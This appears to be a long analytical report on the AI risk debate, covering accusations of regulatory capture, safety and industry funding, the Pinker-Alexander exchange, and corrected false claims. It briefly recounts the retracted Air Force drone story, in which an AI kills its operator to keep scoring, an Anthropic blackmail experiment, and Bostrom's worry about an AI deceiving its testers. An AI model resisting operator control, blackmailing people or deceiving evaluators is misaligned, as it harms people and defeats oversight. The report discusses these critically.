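Because of those last three words, the accusation can hold even if the warnings are sincere. Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the fear inside AI companies "is not a marketing stunt", and Serazio can accept that Coxon was sincere. But the accusation then becomes a claim about how customers and investors respond to warnings, rather than about motive, and it needs evidence of those responses.

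Serazio's own research suggests otherwise, at least for customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The companies offered to organise book clubs and help with children's fan letters. If they believed that fear sold subscriptions, they would presumably use it in their advertisements. Investors may respond differently, and a researcher could test this by checking whether the companies' valuations rise after their executives issue a warning.

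The accusation of regulatory capture is blunter. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, with outside monitors and eventually an international agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* calls this an attempt to create an "AI cartel". On this account, companies that developed AI quickly without rules now want rules that are too expensive for anyone else to follow, enforced by evaluators from their own social circle.

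The economics behind this is sound. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion loses 0.05% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million loses half. The rule may benefit the large company overall, even if its executives dislike complying with it.

An accusation of bad motive doesn't have to claim that anyone is insincere. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws closing bars on Sundays had the support of Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold illegal alcohol when the bars were shut. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in a 2023 essay, casting people who honestly fear AI as the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. This form of the accusation is the hardest to answer, because evidence that a campaigner is honest doesn't count against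 it.

The accusation that large AI companies want regulation to hold back start-ups can be checked against the text of the rules and the companies' lobbying. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it burdens the leaders and mostly spares start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the state's earlier bill on catastrophic risk, which Governor Newsom vetoed, so large companies don't always want such rules. The accusation fits Anthropic better, since it concluded after some amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company can also oppose a strict law one year and ask for a mild one the next, so the record weakens the accusation but doesn't refute it.

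### Ideology, profit and territory

Another accusation is that warnings about extinction come from a small ideological network with a few rich donors. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give this some academic support. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to back them up, and little discussion of companies, infrastructure or politics. They also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the idea of existential risk from AI to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres call them TESCREAL, from the movements' initials.

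The accusation is most convincing as an objection to counting how many experts agree. If the same donors pay for the research, the fellowships and the campaign groups, then a hundred experts who seem to agree independently may be repeating one idea, like the players in the marble game who announce "red" because everyone before them did. This is a good reason not to be impressed by a long list of names, but it doesn't make the reasons those people give any stronger or weaker.

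Bareis and colleagues define the network too broadly when they include Andreessen. They write that his and Peter Thiel's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move "the AI X-risk agenda" to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen dismissed the risk in a 2023 essay and has funded efforts to defeat the people who warn about it. According to The Dossier, Vance has asked why the largest AI companies are begging the government to regulate them. If the network includes both the campaigners and their best-funded opponent, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

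Some writers attribute fear of AI to a broader cultural habit of expecting catastrophe. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) points out that people have successively expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and that none has done so. The article concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately from the trend. Readers should likewise evaluate the arguments about AI risk separately from the history of TESCREAL.

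Safety advocates have a matching suspicion about sceptics. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, set it out in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). Baum thought most scepticism at the time was honest, but he expected large companies to develop a strong profit motive for playing down the danger and avoiding regulation, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had. He also expected this tactic to work well for AI, because the subject is uncertain and there are plenty of real sceptics. A company could give honest doubters a larger audience without paying anyone to lie.

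Some people in the safety community also suspect that ethics researchers are protecting their own field. Ethics researchers have built conferences, grants and careers around present harms, and they would lose standing if funders decided that extinction mattered more. Calling extinction risk a distraction serves this interest, since it would direct attention to their own work. But Gebru and Mitchell both lost their jobs at Google after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and someone mainly concerned with her career would have picked a safer topic. Safety researchers also have grants and conferences to protect, and almost every researcher gains when her subject seems important, so this suspicion does little to distinguish the two sides.

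### Interests and prejudices

People also discount speakers for who they are, not only for what they stand to gain or which ideas shaped them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than she deserves. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

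The calculation in the section on formal models gives a way to distinguish the two. A fact about a speaker should reduce a listener's trust only if it makes the speaker more likely to make false claims, or to make claims regardless of whether they are true. A payment can do that, but a person's age or sex can do so only slightly, if at all.

Coxon's critics used both kinds of fact. The article in Prospect calls it odd that a "junior researcher" set off the debate and gives his age, 27. It also suggests that he and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic colleague who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, might be "mere foot soldiers". Their rank is relevant because junior staff probably see less of a company's plans, but Coxon's age adds nothing to that. The objection about rank also doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton, who called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", according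 to the same article.

Singal calls another way of discounting warnings about AI "the Weirdo Argument". Many people who worry about AI come from the rationalist and effective altruist movements, where unusual habits such as polyamory are fairly common. Commentators treat these habits as a reason not to listen to them. Singal thinks the habits are irrelevant, and discloses that he gives money to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved.

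Calling AI companies odd can be relevant when the oddness is part of the argument. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport objects to the "eccentric way" in which a few companies are trying to build AI, which is a reasonable complaint if their method makes accidents more likely. But a reader who agreed with Newport in a comment below the article called the companies' leaders "sci-fi fanboys suffering from arrested development", which doesn't help anyone estimate the chance of an accident.

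Labels make this slide easier. "Doomer" can mean someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain or someone who gives it a 5% chance, and an argument against the first view may not apply to the second. The word isn't always an insult, since the activist Liron Shapira named his own programme Doom Debates. Other labels are only insults. In Shapira's *Are AI Doomers "Calling for Violence" Against AI CEOs*, the investor Steven Balik defends calling Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, an "esoterrorist". They spoke in April 2026, days after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Balik's reason was that Yudkowsky had mentioned airstrikes in a 2023 article in *Time*. Yudkowsky had proposed that governments enforce an international ban on training advanced AI, if necessary by bombing a data centre that broke it. Readers need to read the article to decide whether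 that is a call for terrorism or a proposal about how states should enforce treaties.

People in the AI debate are also accused of hidden allegiances. The writer Robert Wright has accused pro-AI lobbyists of smearing Senator Bernie Sanders and the researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger as stooges of China. Zvi Mowshowitz claimed in *AI #189* (October 2026) that personal attacks on anyone linked to AI safety had become the main strategy for halting its growing support, with effective altruists as the main target. Mowshowitz belongs to the side he says is under attack, and a count of published replies would be better evidence than his impression.

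Fricker was mostly concerned with prejudices such as racism and sexism, which affect a person in every part of life. She called other cases "incidental", and gave the example of journal referees with a dogmatic dislike of a particular research method. Dislike of rationalists is closer to these incidental cases. It rarely affects how a bank or a court treats them, but it can keep a sound argument out of a discussion.

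Sex may matter more for critics of the industry. All four women who replied to the pause letter complained that the debate had ignored evidence of present harms, and Bender still complains that reporters treat people like her as sceptics rather than experts. But these women also work outside the AI companies, so reporters may be discounting them as outsiders, as women or as both. An experimenter could test these explanations by attributing the same criticism to men and women inside and outside the companies.

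### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined on 26 September and gave his arguments in writing in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander answered with his own open letter on 6 October, and Pinker replied again in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

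The exchange helps separate arguments from explanations of character, because neither man's case depends on the other being paid. Some of the passages in the table below come from ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese summary of Pinker's first letter. Alexander quotes another, and Robbins's satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) quotes the last.

| Passage | Writer | What it does |
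|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is the ability to solve particular problems, and any mind can learn about the world only by observation and experiment | Pinker, September | Answers an argument |
| Stories of an AI that sacrifices humanity to make paper clips confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate | Pinker, September | Answers an argument |
| Pinker underestimated language models and the recklessness of AI companies | Pinker, September | Concedes a mistake |
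| Each generation of models has been better than the last at almost everything | Alexander | Answers an argument |
| Pinker's reasoning would also prove that no machine can be bigger than a human | Alexander | Answers an argument, with mockery |
| Pinker was wrong to doubt further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023 | Alexander | Does both |
| Pinker's public writing about AI is "dishonorable" | Alexander | Judges character |
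| Estimates of the chance of extinction are "moods with decimal points" | Pinker, November | Mostly explains the opponent's belief |

Alexander's best reply is that it makes sense to speak of AI becoming more intelligent in general. He points out that the models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. This is a strong answer to the claim that intelligence is only a collection of separate skills, but it doesn't address Pinker's other point, that even a very able mind has to wait for the results of experiments. That point matters for how fast an AI could become dangerous.

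The common factor also can't show how far progress will continue. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to expect it to do so just below human ability. This is an argument against sceptics who are sure that AI will stop there, but it gives no reason to think that progress will continue far beyond human ability.

The joke about size comes from a paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that machines can never be larger than people because size has several dimensions. A snake is longer than a person but not taller, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than both. Alexander is right that "smarter" would be just as clear for an AI that beat people at everything, but it is less clear for one that is ahead on many tasks and behind on others, which is how he describes current AIs.

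Pinker's failed predictions belong to both categories. In 2022 Gary Marcus noticed that language models could not add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to manage it, Pinker doubted it, and GPT-4 did it easily. This is evidence that Alexander had the better forecasting method, which bears on the question. It is also evidence about how much weight Pinker's next forecast deserves, and judging testimony this way is fair because anyone can look up the record.

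Alexander, charging Pinker with dishonour, wrote that he would enjoy reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watching him squirm. Stafforini's *Steven Pinker* quotes an older passage in which Alexander recommended the opposite attitude. He told readers to treat Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and evaluate the ideas, rather than ask whether they respected him.

Steven Pinker mixes criticism of people's reasoning with a remark about the groups they belong to. In a comment on Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people who fear extinction from AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. He meant the habit of building a long chain of reasoning from doubtful assumptions. A reader can test that criticism by listing the assumptions, but the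 remark about membership contains no argument to test.

Pinker's remark about decimal points is harder to classify. ITHome reports that Alexander put the chance of extinction at 20% in June, and that by November Robbins was giving Alexander's estimate as 25–30%. If the number really went up, alarming incidents over the summer or a change of mood could have been the reason. To show that it was only mood, Pinker would have to find a fault in the reasoning behind the higher estimate.

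Robbins observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. Pinker worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents, and wants independent oversight and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow down. They do disagree about the slowdown, but less than a reader would expect from a letter that mentions duelling.

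### Money on the safety side

*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026, gives the fullest account of how safety groups pay to spread their message. The story discloses that *The Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI, which suggests that the *Post* produced it. Readers who trust reporters less because of their employers' interests should therefore trust this story a little less too.

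The Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The money created a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the most influential donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving, declined to comment, and Tallinn didn't respond.

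Part of the network accusation is correct, and the donors' own documents support it. In 2017 the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation's page about the grant disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Both the closeness of these ties and the detail of the disclosure are unusual.

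Some of the money paid for people in government and the press. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Open Philanthropy has also funded, trains reporters and places them in newsrooms. Tarbell publishes Transformer, the newsletter whose criticism of the safety community's insularity appears in this report's opening section. That criticism is at least some evidence that a grant doesn't guarantee favourable coverage.

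More recently, safety groups have turned to people with large followings on social media. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced video creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of what they post in that time to be about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, gets far more views by paying established YouTube channels to make videos with it than from its own channel. The videos on its own channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million, about two hundred times as many, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

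They didn't buy the presenter's agreement. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* video, told the newspaper that he took the worry seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The Frame Fellowship's rule also specifies a subject but not a conclusion. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly makes videos about AI and work. But creators who want more funding or viewers still have reasons to choose the alarming version of a story. At the fellowship's closing event, the YouTuber Drew Spartz said that a video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views.

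Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but said many were "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Most campaigners do roughly the opposite of what the capture accusation predicts, and some want to stop work on superintelligence altogether. But Kokotajlo's criticism fits the worry about shared donors and shared houses.

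### Money on the industry side

Companies and investors have spent heavily on elections. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that a new super PAC, Leading the Future, was starting with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on American elections but has to name its donors. Shapira's programme notes for *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* cite a *New York Times* report that Brockman later backed out of a second donation of $25 million. That sum would fund the Future of Life Institute's media programme for over twenty years.

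But the industry is divided. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation (and has no connection with the polling firm Public First). The Inquirer reports that the industry-backed committees call the safety community "doomers" and accuse it of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. Anthropic answers that good governance needs more scrutiny of every AI company, including Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has started his own committee, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

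Super PACs at least report who pays them, but it is much harder to learn who is behind the posts described in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation by Philip Dowdell. He found that over 80 influencers on X had probably received money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The articles covered subjects such as the sale of Nvidia's chips to China and the faults of "AI doomers". Most of the posts gave no sign of being advertisements.

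Model Republic has an interest as well. It is linked to The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, so its staff would presumably be pleased to find misconduct by the industry. But Dowdell published his data and explained how he reached his conclusion:

1. He found more than 8,000 posts, most of them unrelated to AI, with shortened links that passed through the same tracking address before reaching an article.
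2. He connected that address to Urban Legend, a marketing company. Many of the links arrived with a tag naming Urban Legend as their source, and the address had already handled links that *WIRED* traced to the company in 2022.
3. He found the company's terms for influencers in an archived copy of its software from 2023. They promised fees for "conversions", such as clicks and sign-ups.
4. He identified at least two dozen of the campaigns as being about AI.

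This is good evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts in order to pay for results. It doesn't prove that any particular influencer received money for a particular post, which is why Dowdell writes "likely". He gives no sums. Urban Legend declined to comment, and three websites whose articles featured in the campaigns did not respond.

The evidence about who paid Urban Legend is weaker. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a group that doesn't have to name its donors. Dowdell connects the group to Brockman, Andreessen and Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action, a similar group that he links to Sacks. Those campaigns promoted articles by its senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel, who also runs The Dossier. The Dossier accuses safety advocates of posing as neutral experts, so its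 own publisher's interest in the debate is relevant, but that interest doesn't affect whether its argument about compliance costs is sound.

The campaigns only partly match Baum's forecast. Somebody apparently did pay to give one side of the AI debate a larger audience. But the most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are too "woke" and that the Trump administration is right about chips and China, rather than that superintelligence is impossible. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. Urban Legend works for clients with conflicting aims, so the campaigns can't all have served one plan.

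Another tactic is to impersonate the other side. In June 2026, reports by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and by Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, linked anonymous accounts that posed as AI pessimists to an industry-backed political committee. A fake pessimist can do more damage than an open opponent. If he makes crude arguments, readers may conclude that real pessimists have no better ones, and once he is exposed, readers have a reason to suspect sincere pessimists who post anonymously.

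### What a payment can settle

Paying someone to make a claim does not show that the claim is false. Safety groups have paid people to say that AI could cause human extinction. If a company paid someone to say that AI could not, one of the two claims would still have to be true.

Money affects how much a listener should rely on a speaker's word, as the calculation in the section on formal models showed. If the speaker hides a payment that would have made her suspicious, she will believe him more than she should. Disclosure lets her adjust for the payment herself. When hidden payments are discovered, honest speakers are hurt too, because she can no longer tell which speakers to believe.

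A donor may pay a person to say something he doesn't believe, or may pay someone who already believes it to say it more often. Most grants for safety research are probably of the second kind, and so is most of what Baum expected companies to do. In that case the funded person gives the same reasons he would have given anyway, but more people are now giving them. A listener should therefore give less weight to how many people are speaking and look for reasons she hasn't yet heard.

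Readers don't have time to check every claim, so knowing who funded a claim is most useful for deciding what to check. The tobacco industry publicized some true findings and left out others. When a funded group reports that an AI system attempted blackmail, a reader should first look for how many trials the group ran and what happened in the other trials, and when an industry group promotes a study showing that regulation costs jobs, for studies it didn't promote. If the claim holds up to these checks, its funding no longer matters.

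### Attempts at a truce

Researchers were trying to reconcile the two communities well before the pause letter, but their efforts did not prevent the quarrel of 2023. In the same year as his paper on scepticism, Baum proposed a reconciliation between people who focus on near-term AI and those who focus on long-term AI. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the two sets of concerns were connected.

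After that quarrel, Bristow and colleagues added five practical proposals to their argument that the opposition between ethics and safety is a false binary:

- Institutions should give different teams responsibility for different concerns.
- Researchers from many disciplines should work together.
- Researchers should test disputed claims empirically where they can.
- People should say so publicly when they agree with the other side.
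- Companies and governments should let more people contribute to decisions about AI.

The proposal about disputed claims has the clearest result so far. Despite their limits, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made it much harder to argue that a few headlines about extinction stop people caring about present harms. Critics who say that extinction risk is a distraction now have better reason to focus on money and legislators' time instead.

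Bristow and colleagues call people who publicly agree with the other side "surprising validators". Their agreement is persuasive for the same reason that an admission against interest is. Pinker did something like this when he conceded that he had underestimated language models and the companies' recklessness. The concession did not stop Alexander from calling Pinker's writing dishonourable ten days later.

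It is hard to find any change that resulted from the proposals. Some participants were unimpressed by the 2026 conference meant to bring the fields together. Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money flowing into the opposing camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues made a similar complaint three years earlier.

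Campaigners have had more success with a narrower kind of agreement. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank all endorsed a declaration of priorities for AI policy. Its aims included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and accountability for AI companies. Many of the signatories don't share the safety community's worst fears, and they could sign without settling whether extinction or unfair treatment was the greater danger. Growing public anger at AI companies, rather than any paper about bridging the divide, seems to have brought them together.

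## False and distorted claims about AI and their effect on later arguments

Readers can't tell from funding records whether a claim about AI is true, but they can often check the claim itself. Forecasts are harder to check. Nobody can show in 2026 that AI won't cause human extinction by 2050, and if people are still here in 2050, that won't refute someone who put the chance at 20%. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) similarly argues that policymakers can neither prove nor disprove that superintelligence will exist, so they have to rely on assumptions and inferences.

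Much of what people say about AI risk concerns the past or present, though, and those claims can be plainly wrong. Errors come in four main kinds:

- *False reports of events.* Somebody says that an AI system did something it never did.
- *False reports of a text or argument.* Somebody attributes to a bill, a paper or an opponent a claim that isn't there.
- *Real results without their conditions.* A headline about an AI that attempted blackmail may leave out that researchers staged the situation to see what it would do.
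- *Overconfident forecasts.* The outcome is unknown, but readers can check whether the evidence supports so much certainty. When Axios turned the "could" of Chan and colleagues into "will", it misreported a text and produced an overconfident forecast at the same time.

### Baum on countering misinformation

Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) was the first extended treatment of the problem. It separates claims that are already clearly false from claims that may turn out to be false. Its main example of a clearly false claim is Steven Pinker's 2018 statement that "there are no projects to build an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects). Baum had counted 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, where Pinker works.

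Pinker also called the concept of AGI "barely coherent". Baum treats this as equally false, because AGI has its own journal and professional society. But these show only that people study the idea. Pinker and Scott Alexander were still arguing in 2026 about much the same question, whether general intelligence makes sense as a concept, so even Baum's clearest example is partly an open dispute.

Baum thinks preventing misinformation is better than correcting it, because people find it hard to unlearn what they have heard. In one set of experiments, participants read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story.

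He proposes five ways to prevent misinformation and four ways to correct it, most of them modelled on other fields:

| Aim | Strategy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Teach prominent people about superintelligence | Climate briefings for television weather presenters |
| Prevent | Make false claims costly to a speaker's reputation | Letters warning American state legislators about fact-checkers, which reduced their false statements |
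| Prevent | Organise against companies that mislead | Google employees' protest against a military AI project |
| Prevent | Point reporters towards open questions | Debating carbon taxes instead of whether the climate is warming |
| Prevent | Use the law | A court ruling against American tobacco companies |
| Correct | Build expert consensus and publicise it | Messages about the consensus on climate change |
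| Correct | Address people's reasons for resisting the truth | Experiments in which people first reaffirmed their own worth |
| Correct | Warn people before they hear a false claim | "Inoculation" against climate misinformation |
| Correct | Explain in detail why a claim is wrong | Science teaching |

The climate research supports some of these strategies for AI better than others. Telling people that climate scientists agree made them more likely to accept the science, whatever their politics. But in 2018 experts on superintelligence disagreed about whether it was possible, so there was no consensus to publicise. Baum therefore recommends building a consensus first. He also doubts that the law would help much, since the tobacco case took ten years and AI changes faster.

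A more serious objection is that honest disagreement can be labeled "misinformation". Nick Bostrom worries that a dangerous AI could deceive its testers until it was too late to stop it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects such a system to reveal that it is dangerous while it is still weak. Baum says that for any given system only one of them can be right, and that the other view "would qualify as misinformation". By that standard, anyone who turns out to be wrong in an honest debate has spread misinformation, and nobody can tell who that is until the debate is settled. A campaign to damage misinformers' reputations could then punish people for holding a minority view.

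Baum aims his advice mainly at clearly false claims and takes no side in the open debates, but others are less careful. An earlier edition of Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey, written by Yampolskiy alone, compares "AI risk denial" with climate denial and defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. But the consensus it describes is largely that of the AI safety community, and it also quotes a 2009 panel of AI experts who were sceptical. Yampolskiy does prefer the milder word "skepticism" for doubts about future systems. He also lists names that sceptics have used for people like him, including "fearmongers" and "AI weenies", so both sides use labels instead of answering each other's arguments.

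The word does less harm when people use it only for claims they can already check. Four such claims, from 2017 to 2025, show how errors start and what happens to the corrections. Two exaggerated the danger of AI escaping control, one the cost of regulating AI, and one a present harm.

### Facebook's chatbots

In 2017 Facebook's researchers trained chatbots to negotiate with one another. They didn't reward the programs for using English, and the programs drifted into wording of their own. The researchers then changed the experiment. One of them, Mike Lewis, explained that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", as The Independent reported.

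The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected headlines including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI". The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian channel Seven News called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) rejected these accounts on 1 August, the day after the excitement peaked.

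Corrections came quickly. They differed on whether the system had been shut down, which was arguable, but the claim of panic was false. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, wrote that the researchers had only reprogrammed the system. eWeek's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* accepted that there had been a shutdown, but quoted a Facebook spokesperson who said the private language was affecting the study and wasn't what the researchers had set out to investigate.

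The false version was still circulating four years later, in July 2021, when Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* found recent posts that repeated it, often with pictures of frightening robots. The posts had received only hundreds of interactions, but they show that the correction hadn't reached everyone.

### The Air Force drone

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023 about a drone assigned to destroy enemy air defences. The drone earned points for hitting targets, but its human operator sometimes forbade a strike. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes Hamilton as saying, "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective." He said that when the trainers took away points for killing the operator,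 the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

None of this had happened, even in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reproduces a notice that the society added to its website on 2 June. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run such a test and didn't need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any simulation had taken place.

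Several publications corrected their stories. PC Gamer changed its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* and added an update at the top. Vice rewrote its opening, although the article's web address still contains the claim that a drone killed its operator in a simulated test. On 5 June PolitiFact was checking a version on Instagram that left out the correction.

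Hamilton's retraction meant the story was no longer evidence, but it didn't refute the argument. The thought experiment has the same structure as Stuart Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot, and a listener can examine that reasoning without believing that anybody tested it. Stratton and Kehrt did roughly this in a later article for The War Horse, which reports the Air Force's denial and points out that the denial didn't rule out such an outcome.

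### Jail for AI developers

California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing over $500 million in damage. An early version would also have made them submit safety statements about their models under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter saying that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software.

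The bill's author, Wiener (2024), called this "categorically false" on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who made an honest but mistaken prediction would not have committed it. Wiener simplified the bill too, writing that it covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Elsewhere in the letter he acknowledged that it also covered some developers who used massive computing power to adapt an existing model.

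The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had made a milder claim, that the bill would create "civil and in some cases criminal liability". In its 2 August reply to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm conceded that he was "generally correct" about perjury but argued that executives would have to swear to judgments about uncertain future harms. It said they might fear prosecution if they left out a harm, and their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less informative. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* similarly thought perjury suited statements about the past better than predictions about a general-purpose tool.

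The stronger claim persisted after Wiener's rebuttal. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* acknowledged his complaints, then compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber had driven a Mustang. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) was still explaining what perjury means in late September, after legislators had replaced the perjury penalty with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government.

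That change may not have mattered much, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases. A change to the bill's safety standard may have mattered more. The bill originally required "reasonable assurance", defined as something that "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but opponents said that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model. Brookings thinks this misreading probably helped persuade legislators to switch to "reasonable care", a better-established but probably less demanding standard. Governor Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

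### Water in Cerrillos

Karen Hao's bestseller *Empire of AI* (2025) describes a data centre that Google proposed to build in Cerrillos, a district of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. Hao wrote that the data centre might need "more than one thousand times" as much water as all the district's residents together. The blogger Andy Masley (2025), who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that the calculation implied each resident used less than 0.2 litres a day, and guessed that somebody had confused litres with cubic metres.

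He was right. In a correction dated 17 December 2025, Hao (2025) traced the error to a Chilean government document that gave the wrong unit, and set out the arithmetic:

- Google's application allowed for 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year.
- The book gave the residents' use in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres, which makes the data centre's use 1,045 times as large.
- The residents actually used 5,097,946,720 litres, which makes it 1.045 times as large.

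The book now says that the data centre could use more water than the district's whole population. Hao also corrected a sentence that said AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave that figure for *withdrawal*, which includes water that power plants take from a river and put back. The study's estimate for consumption was about 9% as large.

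Hao and Masley still disagree about the Chilean figure. The 169 litres a second is a maximum, and Masley points out that a Google site in Oregon used only about a fifth of a similar allowance. Hao replies that there is no strong scientific support for any discount to the maximum when a data centre doesn't exist yet, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain.

Masley also claimed more than the evidence supported. He wrote that Hao was "off by a factor of 4500", but only a factor of 1,000 is a proven error. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from his estimate that the data centre would use about a fifth of its allowance. He also said she had claimed that the data centre "is using" the water, when she had written "could use". Google later halted the project, after a court told it to reconsider the effect of climate change on the local groundwater.

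Hao had already repeated the mistaken figure outside the book, in an interview with Tech Policy Press. But the correction also spread unusually well. Masley praised her for it, WIRED covered the dispute, and the subject came up again in July 2026 on a Carnegie Endowment podcast. The introduction to Bateman and Masley (2026) overstated the error, however, by saying that a bestselling book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times". The thousandfold error was in the figure for one proposed building, while the worldwide figure was off by a factor of about eleven.

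### What an error does to later arguments

A debunked story can discredit sound claims that resemble it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI systems will resist human control, then hears the drone story and raises her estimate to 30%. When she learns that it was false, she should go back to 10%. If she drops to 5%, she is treating one colonel's mistake as evidence that the risk is lower. That would be reasonable only if she thought that people who had true examples would have used them instead.

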